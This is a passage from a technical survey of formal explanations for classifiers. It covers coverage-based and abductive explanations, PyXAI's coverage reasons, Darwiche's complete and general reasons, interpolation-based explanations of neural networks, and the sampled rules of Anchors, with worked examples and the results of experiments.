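Constraints can also create short explanations that apply to very few inputs. Suppose there are three yes-or-no features, and the class is 1 exactly when $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both 1. Suppose also that $f_3$ can be 1 only if $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both 1. The feasible inputs are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

The instance (1, 1, 1) has two AXps, $\{f_1, f_2\}$ and $\{f_3\}$. The second is an AXp because $f_3$ can be 1 only when the class is 1. It is shorter but covers only the instance itself, while $\{f_1, f_2\}$ also covers (1, 1, 0). The doubling argument, by which a shorter explanation of two-valued features covers more, fails here because $f_1$ and $f_2$ must both be 1 whenever $f_3$ is 1.

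The result depends on the exact constraint:

| Which inputs can occur | Is $\{f_3\}$ sufficient? | Inputs with $f_3 = 1$ | Inputs with $f_1 = f_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | no | 4 | 2 |
| $f_3 = 1$ only if $f_1 = f_2 = 1$ | yes | 1 | 2 |
| $f_3 = 1$ exactly when $f_1 = f_2 = 1$ | yes | 1 | 1 |

The deletion algorithm is more likely to return the narrow explanation, $\{f_3\}$, which covers only the instance. It does so in four of the six possible orders, those that start with $f_1$ or $f_2$. If it tries to drop $f_3$ first, it returns $\{f_1, f_2\}$. Measuring coverage as a share of the whole feature space also favours $\{f_3\}$. The product formula of Izza and colleagues gives it a share of 1/2 and $\{f_1, f_2\}$ a share of 1/4, because the formula also counts inputs that cannot occur.

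Gorji and Rubin saw this conflict and chose not to require the widest coverage, since doing so might eliminate shorter explanations. Their definition accepts both AXps. However, the case against $\{f_3\}$ is stronger than a difference of one input suggests. The classifier does not use $f_3$, so a person who received this explanation and changed $f_3$ would get the same decision.

*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the features of an input are either all true or all false. Each feature on its own is then a sufficient explanation of any decision, whichever features the classifier uses.

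### Comparing explanations by the inputs that can occur

Cooper and Amgoud presented a definition in 2023 that puts coverage first. They count only feasible inputs, so the coverage of a set of conditions $E$ is

$$\mathrm{cov}(E) = \{x \in \mathbb{F} : C(x) \text{ and } x \text{ meets } E\}.$$

A set $E'$ *subsumes* $E$ if $\mathrm{cov}(E) \subseteq \mathrm{cov}(E')$, and strictly subsumes $E$ if it also covers an input that $E$ does not. A *coverage-based explanation* is a sufficient set of the instance's values that no other sufficient set strictly subsumes. In the example with three features, $\{f_1, f_2\}$ strictly subsumes $\{f_3\}$, so only $\{f_1, f_2\}$ is a coverage-based explanation.

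One of their examples has two features, whether a patient is a woman and whether the patient is pregnant, and the constraint that only women can be pregnant. The classifier outputs 1 if either feature is 1. For a pregnant woman, "woman" and "pregnant" are each an AXp, with or without the constraint. Without the constraint, each covers one input that the other does not, so neither is more general. The constraint rules out pregnant men, the only input that "pregnant" covered and "woman" did not. "Woman" then covers every feasible input that "pregnant" covers, plus women who are not pregnant, so it is the only coverage-based explanation.

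A more general explanation may also need more features. Cooper and Amgoud (2022), in *Coverage-based explanations for classifiers*, consider admission to a master's course. The classifier accepts applicants who meet three requirements:

- a degree in computer science, mathematics or electrical engineering
- an exam mark of at least 60 or some work experience
- a class in programming or in algorithmics

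There are two constraints. Every computer science graduate has taken both classes, and everyone who has taken both and scored at least 60 has one of the three degrees. One applicant has a computer science degree, a mark of 65, both classes and no work experience.

This applicant has a two-feature AXp, "computer science degree and a mark of 65", and a three-feature AXp, "a mark of 65 and both classes". The longer one strictly subsumes the shorter, because every computer science graduate has taken both classes. It also covers mathematicians and engineers with the same mark and classes. If people can hold several degrees, the longer AXp allows seven combinations of degrees and the shorter one allows four.

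Constraints can produce a huge number of AXps, and comparing coverage can remove nearly all of them. In another example from Cooper and Amgoud, there are $n$ yes-or-no features, and the last one is 1 exactly when at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ of the others are 1. The classifier outputs the last feature. If all features are 1, $\{f_n\}$ is an AXp, but so is every set of $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ features from the first $n-1$, since that many 1s force the last feature to be 1. There are $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ such sets for $n = 11$ and 184,756 for $n = 21$. (The paper gives $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$, which would be 462 for $n = 11$, but the sets contain only features from the first $n-1$.)

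With 11 features, each of the 252 sets leaves five features free and covers 32 feasible inputs. The single condition $f_{11} = 1$ covers 638 of the 1,024 feasible inputs, including every input that the other sets cover, so it is the only coverage-based explanation.

Cooper and Amgoud call the 252 other explanations superfluous, which seems right for this classifier because it uses only $f_{11}$. But suppose a second classifier counted the ones among the first ten features and ignored $f_{11}$. It would give the same class as the first on every feasible input, so $\{f_{11}\}$ would again be its only coverage-based explanation. Wide coverage therefore does not show that the classifier uses the features in the explanation. In the example with $f_3$, coverage happened to pick out the features the classifier uses, but no definition based only on the classes of feasible inputs can do so reliably.

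Two refinements deal with the remaining repetitions. If $f_3$ is 1 exactly when $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both 1, then $\{f_3\}$, $\{f_1, f_2\}$ and $\{f_1, f_2, f_3\}$ are all coverage-based explanations with the same coverage. A *minimal* coverage-based explanation contains no feature that could be dropped, which rules out the set of three. A *preferred* one is a single representative of all the minimal explanations with the same coverage, so a user would see either $\{f_3\}$ or $\{f_1, f_2\}$. Either set satisfies the definition, but choosing the shorter one would not reduce coverage.

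### Why such explanations are harder to check

A single counterexample shows that a set of conditions is not sufficient, and running the classifier once verifies it. Problems whose "no" answers have such short proofs form the class coNP. Checking sufficiency is among the hardest problems in coNP, and adding constraints does not change this as long as it is easy to tell whether an input is feasible.

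The claim that an explanation is coverage-based is harder to refute. Refuting it requires a rival that covers more, but the rival counts only if it is sufficient, and verifying that means searching for counterexamples again. Confirming the claim requires showing that every possible rival either has a counterexample or covers nothing new. The question therefore has the form "for every rival, is there an input that rules it out?"

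Cooper and Amgoud prove that this test is complete for $\Pi_2^P$, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. It is therefore as hard as any problem of the form "for every choice of these values, is there a choice of those that makes the formula true?". Complexity theorists believe that no algorithm can solve all such problems with a reasonable number of calls to an ordinary SAT solver.

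Finding the AXp that covers the most feasible inputs would be harder still. Cooper and Amgoud's 2022 slides list the test for such an AXp as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The number of inputs that an AXp covers is a simple product when there are no constraints, but otherwise the remaining combinations have to be counted. Comparing explanations by subsumption avoids this counting.

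### A search with at most n steps

Cooper and Amgoud's search starts with all $n$ of the instance's values as the explanation. Each step uses an *oracle*, an imagined subprogram that solves the hard test in one call, to check whether a sufficient set with strictly wider coverage exists. If so, that set replaces the current explanation. Otherwise, the search stops.

The oracle does not have to consider every set of features. Every input that meets the current explanation must also meet the rival, so the rival can contain only those values of the instance that the current explanation and the constraints together imply. Let $L$ be the set of these implied values. In the example with three features, the search runs as follows:

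| Call | Current explanation | $L$ | Broader sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $f_1, f_2, f_3$ | $f_1, f_2, f_3$ | $f_1, f_2$ |
| 2 | $f_1, f_2$ | $f_1, f_2$ | none |

The search cannot end at $\{f_3\}$. In the first call, $\{f_3\}$ and the current explanation both cover only the instance, so $\{f_3\}$ is no broader. Even if the search had started from $\{f_3\}$, the oracle would have found $\{f_1, f_2\}$, because $f_3$ implies the other two values.

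At most $n$ calls are necessary. The current explanation implies its replacement, so the replacement implies only values already in $L$. If it implied all of them, it would also imply the current explanation, and the two would have the same coverage. Each step therefore removes at least one value from $L$, which starts with $n$ values.

A further pass removes redundant features to produce a minimal explanation. Cooper and Amgoud allow two SAT calls per feature, one to check that the smaller set is still sufficient and one to check that its coverage hasn't changed. The second call is unnecessary. Dropping a feature cannot reduce coverage, and no sufficient set covers more than a coverage-based explanation, so a smaller set that passes the first check must have the same coverage.

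The bound of $n$ calls is a poor guide to running time, because each call solves a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Cooper and Amgoud's subprogram for these calls removes conditions one by one and backtracks, and in the worst case it tries exponentially many sets. Without constraints, $L$ never contains more than the current explanation, and the whole method reduces to the deletion algorithm.

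### Coverage reasons in PyXAI

The CRIL notebook with the conditions on $A_1$ and $A_2$ belongs to PyXAI, a Python library that explains tree-based models. PyXAI's *Coverage Reasons* uses Cooper and Amgoud's definition under the name "coverage reason". The user declares which features are numerical, categorical or binary, and the library derives the constraints from these types. PyXAI's *Class ExplainerBT (extends Explainer)*, the reference page for boosted trees, gives as examples constraints that link the thresholds of a numerical feature and constraints that prevent a categorical feature from taking two values at once.

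Constraints of these two kinds are much simpler than the general case because they link only conditions on the same feature. A coverage reason is then a box around the instance that cannot grow in any direction without letting in a counterexample. PyXAI finds one with a greedy algorithm that widens the box one feature at a time, in a chosen order. This is enough because, if a larger sufficient box existed, the current box could safely grow towards it in one direction. Each step therefore needs only an ordinary sufficiency check, and the second-level problem does not arise.

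An inflated explanation is also a box that cannot grow, so for tree models it is a coverage reason, but not every coverage reason is an inflated explanation. In the earlier example with the instance (0.95, 0.5), the strip that covers 0.1 of the space and the box that covers 0.81 are both coverage reasons. PyXAI's guarantee of generality therefore does not rule out the much smaller strip.

The order in which features are processed determines which coverage reason the user receives. In the notebook's example, a loan applicant has an annual income of 33,000 dollars and a permanent position. Processing the position first gives the explanation that the income is at least 20,000 dollars, while processing the income first gives the explanation that the position is permanent.

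PyXAI's documentation also applies the method to Australian credit approvals, a dataset with 14 features and 690 rows. For one decision by a forest of 100 trees, the coverage reason has 473 yes-or-no conditions. Many are redundant, since a value that is at most 5 is also at most 6. Expressed in terms of the original features, the reason has only nine conditions, such as A14 being at most 5.

These nine conditions still cover only a small share of the possible combinations. Six of them fix a categorical or binary feature to one of its 3, 14, 8, 3, 2 and 2 possible values, respectively. If every value counts equally, these six together cover one in 4,032 combinations, and the three numerical ranges reduce the share further. No larger sufficient box contains this one, but a different feature order might give a box with much higher coverage.

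The decision-tree version of PyXAI's *Coverage Reasons* shows a June 2026 run on the same data, in which the coverage reason for one decision by a single tree had six conditions. Four are one-sided limits on numerical features, one excludes a single category out of eight, and one fixes a binary feature. The last two together allow 44% of the combinations of values for those two features. This coverage reason was already minimal. One decision per model is too little evidence to compare trees with forests.

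Removing redundant conditions can be slow. For boosted trees, PyXAI calls a mixed-integer solver for each condition it tries to remove. According to its documentation, this may take a long time when the model is large or the explanation has many conditions.

### When a constraint is false

An explanation that relies on a constraint is proven only for inputs that satisfy it. The constraints that PyXAI derives from feature types hold for every input as long as the types are right, because no number can be both above 30 and at most 20. Gorji and Rubin assume that no input ever violates any of the constraints. Rules extracted from a dataset need a stronger assumption, and *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* describes its rules as valid if the dataset is "assumed to be trustable".

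A hospital may well have a record of a pregnant patient listed as a man, because the patient is a trans man or because someone made a typing error. The effect on an explanation depends on the classifier. In the example above, the classifier outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. The explanations "woman" and "pregnant" both stay correct when this record is included, but "woman" no longer covers everything that "pregnant" covers, so it is no longer more general.

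In a variant from Cooper and Amgoud's 2022 slides, the classifier outputs 1 only for patients who are women and pregnant. The constraint that every pregnant patient is a woman then shortens the explanation from both features to "pregnant". This explanation is wrong for the unexpected patient, who is pregnant but not a woman, because the classifier outputs 0. The proof is valid, but it assumes the constraint, which this patient violates.

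Finding no exceptions to a rule in a dataset is limited evidence that the rule always holds. If a rule held in all 30 randomly sampled cases to which it applied, its exception rate could still be as high as about one in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 cases, it could be about one in a hundred. The risk of exceptions is higher if a program searched through many candidate rules and kept those without exceptions. Requiring more supporting rows for each rule lowers the risk but leaves fewer rules for shortening explanations. Checking explanations only against a dataset is the extreme case, because it amounts to a constraint that no other inputs exist.

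Preferring wide coverage sometimes protects against false constraints. In the example with three features, $\{f_1, f_2\}$ is correct whatever values $f_3$ can take, while $\{f_3\}$ is wrong if (0, 0, 1) can occur. In the admissions example, the broader explanation is the riskier one. It consists of a mark of 65 and both classes, and is correct only if everyone with those results has one of the three degrees. A physics graduate could easily be an exception. The narrower explanation depends on a much safer assumption, that computer science graduates have taken programming or algorithmics.

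A solver can test whether an explanation depends on a doubtful constraint by repeating the sufficiency check without it, which takes one more call. If the solver finds no counterexample, the explanation stays correct even if the constraint is false. If it finds one, such as the pregnant man, an expert can judge whether that input could occur. When there is doubt, it is safer to state the constraint as part of the explanation. "Pregnant" then becomes "pregnant and listed as a woman", which has two conditions again.

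## What if an explanation need not be one range per feature?

Every explanation so far has been a box, with one allowed set or range of values for each feature. Without this restriction, an explanation can cover more inputs, in the extreme case the whole class, but the formula is longer and harder to read.

A box leaves part of a class uncovered when the boundary of the class is slanted. The earlier classifier outputs "positive" if $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$. If its inputs are drawn as a square, with $x_1$ running from left to right and $x_2$ from bottom to top, both from 0 to 1, the positive inputs form the triangle above the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right. The best box, with its coverage of 0.25, fills only half of this triangle. The uncovered share grows quickly with more features. If a positive output requires $d$ features between 0 and 1 to add up to at least $d-1$, the largest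 box covers a share of $d!/d^d$ of the positive inputs, which is 22% for three features and about 0.04% for ten.

A box also does badly when the class is a union of several pieces. Darwiche gives the example of a decision tree that uses only a person's age and body mass index (BMI):

| BMI | Under 18 | 18 to under 40 | 40 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or over | yes | yes | yes |
| 27 to under 30 | no | yes | yes |
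| 25 to under 27 | no | no | yes |
| Under 25 | no | no | no |

The "yes" cells form a staircase. For a 42-year-old with a BMI of 28, one box that cannot grow is "at least 18, with a BMI of at least 27", which covers four cells. Another is "at least 40, with a BMI of at least 25", which covers three. Joining the two boxes with "or" covers five of the six "yes" cells.

### Joining all the AXps of a decision

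The simplest way to go beyond a single box is to combine all the AXps of an instance. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define the *complete reason* for a decision as all of its AXps joined by "or". In one example, a college admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of high grades, work experience or a previous application. Greg passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before, but his grades are not high. His two AXps are "passed and has applied before" and "passed and has work experience", so the complete reason is "passed, and has applied before or has work experience".

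Four yes-or-no features give 16 possible applicants. Each of Greg's AXps covers four of them, the complete reason covers six, and the college admits seven. The seventh is a first-time applicant without work experience who passed the exam and has high grades. The complete reason does not cover her because her admission depends on high grades, which Greg lacks.

The complete reason can also be defined as the weakest formula (the one that covers the most inputs) that guarantees the class and combines only the instance's own values, using "and" and "or". Darwiche points out that without a limit like this, the weakest formula would describe the whole class. That formula would have the widest possible coverage, but it would be the same for every admitted applicant, and we would learn nothing from it about Greg's case.

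The AXps can be recovered from the complete reason because they are its prime implicants. A *prime implicant* of a formula is a list of conditions, joined by "and", that guarantees the formula is true but no longer does if any condition is dropped or widened.

Having all the AXps can also prevent a wrong conclusion. In another of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a classifier admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three other conditions: they passed the exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. If she received only the AXp "good grades and a rich hometown", she might think her hometown got her in. But "good grades and passed the exam" is also an AXp, so the classifier would have admitted her wherever she came from. The first AXp does prove that the classifier is biased, because the classifier must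 treat some other applicants differently depending on their hometown.

### Allowing every condition that the instance meets

The complete reason has the same weakness as the AXps it consists of, because it uses only exact values. For the 42-year-old, it covers a single cell of the staircase, "40 or over, with a BMI from 27 to under 30". Ji and Darwiche therefore define the *general reason*, the weakest formula that guarantees the class and is built from conditions the instance meets, such as "at least 18" for the 42-year-old. It covers all five cells that the two boxes cover together. If every feature has only two values, the general reason and the complete reason are the same.

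The general reason covers an input exactly when every mixture of the input's values and the instance's values has the same class as the instance. The sixth "yes" cell, "under 18 with a BMI of 30 or over", is not covered because the mixture "under 18 with a BMI of 28" gets a "no".

In the square with the diagonal, the same test for the instance (0.8, 0.8) accepts all positive inputs whose values are both at least 0.2. These inputs cover 0.46 of the square, which is almost all of the 0.5 that is positive. However, describing this shape exactly would take infinitely many boxes. Ji and Darwiche's method needs features with finitely many values or intervals, so it suits trees better than slanted boundaries.

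Darwiche's main example is a patient called Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. A decision tree answers "yes" for her when asked whether she has a certain disease. It answers "no" for everyone without diabetes. For people with diabetes, its answers are:

| Weight | A | B | AB | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Normal | yes | yes | no | no |
| Over | yes | yes | yes | yes |

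Lara has two AXps. "Diabetes and overweight" covers four inputs, and "diabetes and type A" covers three. Since they share one input, the complete reason covers six. The general reason covers all nine "yes" inputs, so in this case it does describe the whole class. It has three prime implicants, which are the largest boxes around Lara:

| Prime implicant | Inputs covered | Variable-minimal |
|---|---|---|
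| Diabetes, overweight | 4 | yes |
| Diabetes, type A or B | 6 | yes |
| Diabetes, under- or overweight, type A, B or AB | 6 | no |

A prime implicant is *variable-minimal* if no other prime implicant uses only some of its features. Ji and Darwiche call the variable-minimal prime implicants of the general reason *general sufficient reasons*. Lara has two of these. The box in the last row is not one because it restricts both weight and blood type, while each of the other two boxes restricts only one of them.

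They argue for discarding the box because general sufficient reasons correspond to AXps. Narrowing each condition in a general sufficient reason to the instance's own value always gives an AXp, and every AXp can be obtained this way. Narrowing the discarded box gives "diabetes, overweight and type A", which is not an AXp because either the weight or the blood type could be dropped. For categorical features, general sufficient reasons are therefore the same as inflated explanations.

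Lara's two general sufficient reasons leave out the underweight patient with diabetes and type AB, whom only the discarded box covers. That is one input out of nine, but the loss can be much larger. In the earlier example with the box that covers 0.81 of the feature space, the only general sufficient reason is the strip that covers 0.1, while the general reason covers 0.82. Ji and Darwiche acknowledge that the general reason can contain information that the general sufficient reasons leave out. They also mention an earlier proposal, which Darwiche co-wrote, that kept all the prime implicants. Keeping them all is the better choice for someone who wants wide coverage.

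The general reason also makes contrastive explanations more precise. Lara's CXp {weight, blood type} means only that some way of changing both features leads to a "no", and three of the six possible ways do. Darwiche uses the general reason to derive conditions such that violating them in any way changes the decision. One is "overweight, or type A, B or AB". To violate it, Lara would need type O and a weight that is normal or under, and the tree answers "no" for either weight.

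### Which classifiers allow this efficiently

An instance can have exponentially many AXps, so listing them all and joining them is often infeasible. But if the formula for the class has a suitable form, software can compute the reasons without listing the AXps. For example, the college's rule is "passed, and has applied before or has high grades or has work experience". Greg does not have high grades, so deleting that condition from the rule gives his complete reason.

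This shortcut works for the general reason whenever the parts joined by "or" share no features, a property called *OR-decomposability*. The program replaces every condition that the instance fails with "false" and simplifies, which takes time proportional to the length of the formula. Without the property, the result can be incomplete. For example, suppose the class is "$X$ and $Z$, or $Y$ and not $Z$" and all three are true in the instance. Replacing "not $Z$" with "false" leaves only "$X$ and $Z$". But "$X$ and $Y$" is also sufficient, and the method misses it because both parts contain $Z$.

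Decision trees are easy to put into a suitable form. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) directly constructs the complete reason for decision trees and for decision graphs, whose branches can rejoin. Ji and Darwiche do the same for the general reason. A path may test a feature twice, as often happens in trees with numeric thresholds, as long as the later test only splits the values that are still possible.

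Other models are harder. Darwiche explains that the formulas of a forest's trees are easy to combine into one formula for the majority vote, but the result may not be OR-decomposable, even if each tree's formula is. Darwiche also describes a method for neural networks whose inputs are all yes-or-no and whose neurons all output either 0 or 1. It has handled networks with hundreds of inputs, but most modern networks do not meet these conditions.

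The latest progress is on Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of each class from a network of probabilistic links, for example between diseases and symptoms. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) describes a program that assigns values to the features in groups. As soon as it detects that the remaining features cannot affect whether an input belongs to the class, it stops and treats all inputs that share the values set so far as one case. The program produces an OR-decomposable formula for each class and can handle more than two classes.

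The program solved 492 of 554 test problems with 13 to 30 features, with a limit of four hours per problem, while the previous best program solved 166. On four hard problems with 22 features, the earlier program took between 3.3 and 7.6 hours, and the new one took between 12 seconds and 32 minutes. In the worst case, the new program's running time still grows exponentially with the number of features.

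Zhang and Darwiche also work through a small diagnosis example with three possible disease types and 18 possible inputs. The patient has high blood pressure, a positive scan and a normal heart rate. One AXp covers two inputs and the other covers three. The general reason covers nine. Both of its prime implicants are variable-minimal, so the general sufficient reasons together cover the same nine inputs.

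They measure a formula's size by the number of nodes in a circuit, which stores a repeated part only once. One circuit of 2,453 nodes describes a class with 1,719,892 inputs. That is compact for a computer, but nobody would read it as an explanation. A person would probably need the prime implicants instead, and there may be far too many to list. Darwiche and Ji found that picking out the shortest AXp remains hard even with the complete reason, although their algorithm for it was quite fast in practice.

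### Turning a proof into a more general formula

For neural networks with numeric inputs, Labbaf and colleagues allow formulas made of linear inequalities, such as $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, which can follow a slanted boundary. They call any formula that guarantees a class a *space explanation*. A formula describing the whole class also qualifies, so the definition gives no reason to choose one that covers fewer inputs. In practice, the explanation depends on the method used to produce it, *Craig interpolation*.

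Suppose that two statements $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true. A Craig interpolant is a third statement $I$ with three properties:

- $A$ implies $I$.
- $I$ and $B$ cannot both be true.
- $I$ uses only variables that appear in both $A$ and $B$.

Let $A$ be "the input is the instance", and let $B$ combine the constraints that describe the network and the feature domains with "the class is not $c$". $A$ and $B$ contradict each other because the network assigns class $c$ to the instance. The interpolant $I$ covers the instance because $A$ implies $I$. It is also sufficient, since $I$ contradicts $B$ and so every input that satisfies $I$ has class $c$. The only variables in $A$ are the input features, so $I$ cannot contain variables for the network's internal neurons.

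A solver can derive an interpolant from its proof that $A$ and $B$ contradict each other. For the classifier with the diagonal and the instance (0.8, 0.8), $A$ gives $x_1 \ge 0.8$ and $x_2 \ge 0.8$, and $B$ gives $x_1 + x_2 < 1$. Adding the two inequalities from $A$ gives $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.6$, which contradicts $B$. By Farkas' lemma, any set of linear inequalities without a solution has a proof of this kind, in which a weighted sum of the inequalities leads to a contradiction.

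The same proof yields several interpolants, depending on where between 1 and 1.6 the line is drawn. Labbaf and colleagues compare five algorithms, which they name after the logical strength of the result. A stronger formula covers less. In this example, four of them give:

| Algorithm | Interpolant | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | $x_1 \ge 0.8$ and $x_2 \ge 0.8$ | 0.04 |
| Strong | $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.6$ | 0.08 |
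| Mid | $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.3$ | 0.245 |
| Weak | $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$ | 0.5 |

The weak interpolant covers all the positive inputs, twice as many as the best box does. The fifth algorithm, "weaker", can join inequalities with "or" and often produces much longer formulas.

In a real network, the proof also has to account for whether each neuron is on or off. The interpolant is then usually a list of inequalities that must all hold, and it rarely covers the whole class. But a single solver call is enough to find the proof, because if all inputs are fixed, the value of every neuron follows by simple calculation.

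### Coverage and length in the experiments

Labbaf and colleagues compared the weak algorithm with AXps and interval explanations on their heart-attack network. The table gives averages per explanation. A condition is one equation or inequality, and a feature counts as relaxed if the explanation does not fix it to a single value.

| Explanation | Features relaxed | Conditions | Solver calls | Seconds |
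|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXp | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Intervals, starting from the AXp | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolant, starting from the instance | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Interpolant, starting from the AXp | 100% | 45.3 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Interpolant, starting from the intervals | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 |

(The single call in the last two rows must leave out the calls that produced the starting explanation.)

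Interpolation from the instance is faster than computing an AXp and relaxes every feature, but the resulting formula has more than six times as many conditions. The share of relaxed features is a poor measure of coverage, because a feature counts as relaxed even if its value can change by only a thousandth.

A better test, which a solver can run, is whether one explanation covers everything that another covers. Labbaf and colleagues compared interval explanations with interpolants that started from the instance, and neither contained the other, so it is unclear which covers more. Interpolants that started from the interval explanations have to cover at least those intervals, and they covered strictly more. This is the clearest gain in coverage in the paper, but it raised the average number of conditions from 9.3 to 63.5. The paper does not report volumes, so the size of the gain is unknown.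 The intervals also came from a limited number of attempts at widening, so a more thorough method might have produced wider intervals and a smaller gain.

An explanation's volume can't be judged from the paper's plots, because they project 13 dimensions onto two. An explanation can fill the whole plot while covering only part of the feature space, as Labbaf and colleagues note for the "weaker" algorithm.

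The length of the formulas seems to depend more on the network than on the decision. The weak algorithm needed 51 conditions for the heart-attack network with 50 hidden neurons, about 46 for an obesity network with 40, and 209 for a handwritten-digit network with 200, probably because each neuron adds about one inequality to the proof. The "weaker" algorithm averaged more than 67,000 conditions on the digits. The "stronger" algorithm relaxed no features on any of the three datasets.

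Counting conditions also makes interpolants look simpler than they are. Each condition in an AXp, such as "age 65", mentions one feature, while a single inequality in an interpolant may weight all 13, so a reader has to calculate a weighted sum to check it.

Interpolation scales well with the number of inputs. Labbaf and colleagues enlarged the digit images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels and compared their interpolation tool with VeriX, which computes AXps for neural networks. VeriX's running time rose steeply because it makes one solver call per pixel, while the time for interpolation changed little. With more hidden layers, interpolation slowed down more than VeriX, which they attribute to their solver's lack of optimisations for neural networks.

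### Making the formulas readable again

Labbaf and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas are too complicated to read. One remedy is to delete inequalities that the proof does not need. If all the inequalities must hold, deleting one can only widen the explanation, so the formula becomes both shorter and more general.

On the heart-attack network, a quick version of this clean-up cut the interpolants of the "strong" algorithm from 51 to 44.6 conditions on average. A thorough version, which continues until every remaining condition is necessary, cut them to 3.8, fewer than half as many as in an AXp, although each condition can still involve many features. The thorough version took 16.8 seconds per explanation, about 400 times as long as the interpolation. On the obesity and digit networks, it did not finish within the two hours allowed for each dataset.

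The other remedy is to explain only a few features at a time. Labbaf and colleagues fix the other features at the instance's values and interpolate over a chosen few, such as age and blood pressure. With thorough clean-up, this took 2.5 seconds on the heart-attack network and left 9.4 conditions on average, compared with 7.9 seconds and 17.4 conditions for ordinary interpolants restricted to the same features. For the three feature pairs reported in detail, the focused explanation covered strictly more of the two-dimensional slice in 65% to 89% of cases and never strictly less.

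These explanations can be drawn as a simple plot, and they follow the class boundary closely. One shows the network predicting a high risk as age rises and blood pressure falls. Doctors usually worry about high blood pressure, so this pattern may reflect the network more than the real risk of a heart attack. The explanation also applies only to patients who match the instance exactly on the other 11 features, so its volume in the full feature space is zero, like that of an AXp.

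## How much coverage does a weaker guarantee buy?

A proven explanation allows no exceptions, so a single counterexample stops a box from growing. A rule that is allowed to be wrong about a few of the inputs it covers can grow further, by an amount that depends on the shape of the class.

For the classifier that answers "positive" if $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, the largest box without exceptions covers 0.25 of the square. If 5% of the inputs in the box may be negative, both features can start at 0.41 instead of 0.5, and the box covers 0.35. The gain is much larger with ten features that must add up to at least 9. In the largest box without exceptions, each feature runs from 0.9 to 1. With 5% exceptions, each can start at about 0.846, and the box covers 74 times as much. The larger box still contains only 2.5% of the positive inputs, up from 0.04%.

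A weaker guarantee adds little coverage when an exact box already covers its whole class. In the running example, the high-risk inputs form one rectangle that covers 23.3% of the combinations of age and weight. A rule that is right for at least 95% of the inputs it covers can cover at most 23.3% / 0.95, or about 24.5%.

Researchers also weaken the guarantee by checking fewer inputs, such as only the rows of a dataset or only inputs close to the instance. This makes explanations shorter too, but they do not necessarily cover more inputs.

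### Rules that pass a sampled test

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published Anchors in 2018. From its sample of inputs, the method looks for a rule whose inputs nearly always get the instance's class. *MAnchors* (2025), which describes a faster version, defines the precision of a rule $r$ for an instance $v$ as

$$\mathrm{precision}(r) = \Pr_z\big[\kappa(z) = \kappa(v) \mid z \text{ meets } r\big].$$

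Anchors searches for the rule with the largest coverage among those that very probably reach a precision target, such as 95%. Its rules tend to be short because dropping a condition never reduces coverage.

In March 2026, Fernandes and Rocha compared Anchors with the smallest provable explanations of linear classifiers. The table gives the average number of features per explanation for instances where the model did not abstain.

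| Dataset | Features | Smallest provable explanation | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 4 | 2.86 | 1.37 |
| Vertebral column | 6 | 4.34 | 2.03 |
| Pima diabetes | 8 | 4.17 | 2.49 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 7.15 | 2.63 |
| Credit card | 29 | 15.76 | 0.19 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.69 | 2.05 |
| Covertype | 54 | 20.06 | 4.47 |
| Spambase | 57 | 28.20 | 1.24 |
| Sonar | 60 | 42.33 | 2.72 |
| MNIST (3 or 8) | 784 | 253.2 | 0.16 |

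An average of 0.19 conditions per rule means that at least 81% of the credit card rules had none. An empty rule covers every input, and Anchors can return it whenever it passes the precision test. Nearly all the credit card cases belong to one class, so the empty rule is right more than 95% of the time, but it does not explain any particular decision.

Class frequencies do not justify the empty rules on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The model abstained on three of the 41 digits tested, and Anchors gave all three the empty rule. This implies that the model abstains on almost every image, but it abstained on only 7%. For the other 38 digits, the reported mean and spread are consistent with one six-pixel rule and 37 empty rules. Fernandes and Rocha suggest that sampling has trouble finding complex rules among so many features. Anchors also took over four minutes per image.

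Fernandes and Rocha did not measure coverage or check how many of the Anchors rules were sufficient. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) did check sufficiency in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, using neural networks and 100 images from each of three collections. The features that Anchors selected were sufficient for 25% of the MNIST digits, 17% of the traffic signs in GTSRB and 3% of the photographs in CIFAR-10. Their definition lets the other pixels vary only within a small distance of their original values, so the percentages would be the same or lower if those pixels could take any value. Anchors took about half a second per digit, while their own method took two minutes to find a proven explanation.

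A rule fails this test whether it has one exception in a million or 40% exceptions, so a rule that fails may still be right almost all the time. Anchors only aims for rules that hold 95% of the time. The more practical problem is that users cannot tell where the exceptions are. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeats the original Anchors experiments on income, reoffending and loans. In every case, some rules for opposite classes overlapped, so one input could meet both. The share of such conflicts was often smallest for random forests and largest for logistic regression.

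There is also a theoretical objection to weaker guarantees. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a rule with less than perfect precision gives no information about a decision tree of unlimited depth, because such a tree can fit any behaviour into the exceptions. The rule is informative if its precision is 100% or the tree's depth has a known limit. Someone with good reason to think the model is simple can therefore still learn from an imperfect rule.

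### Keeping the class with high probability

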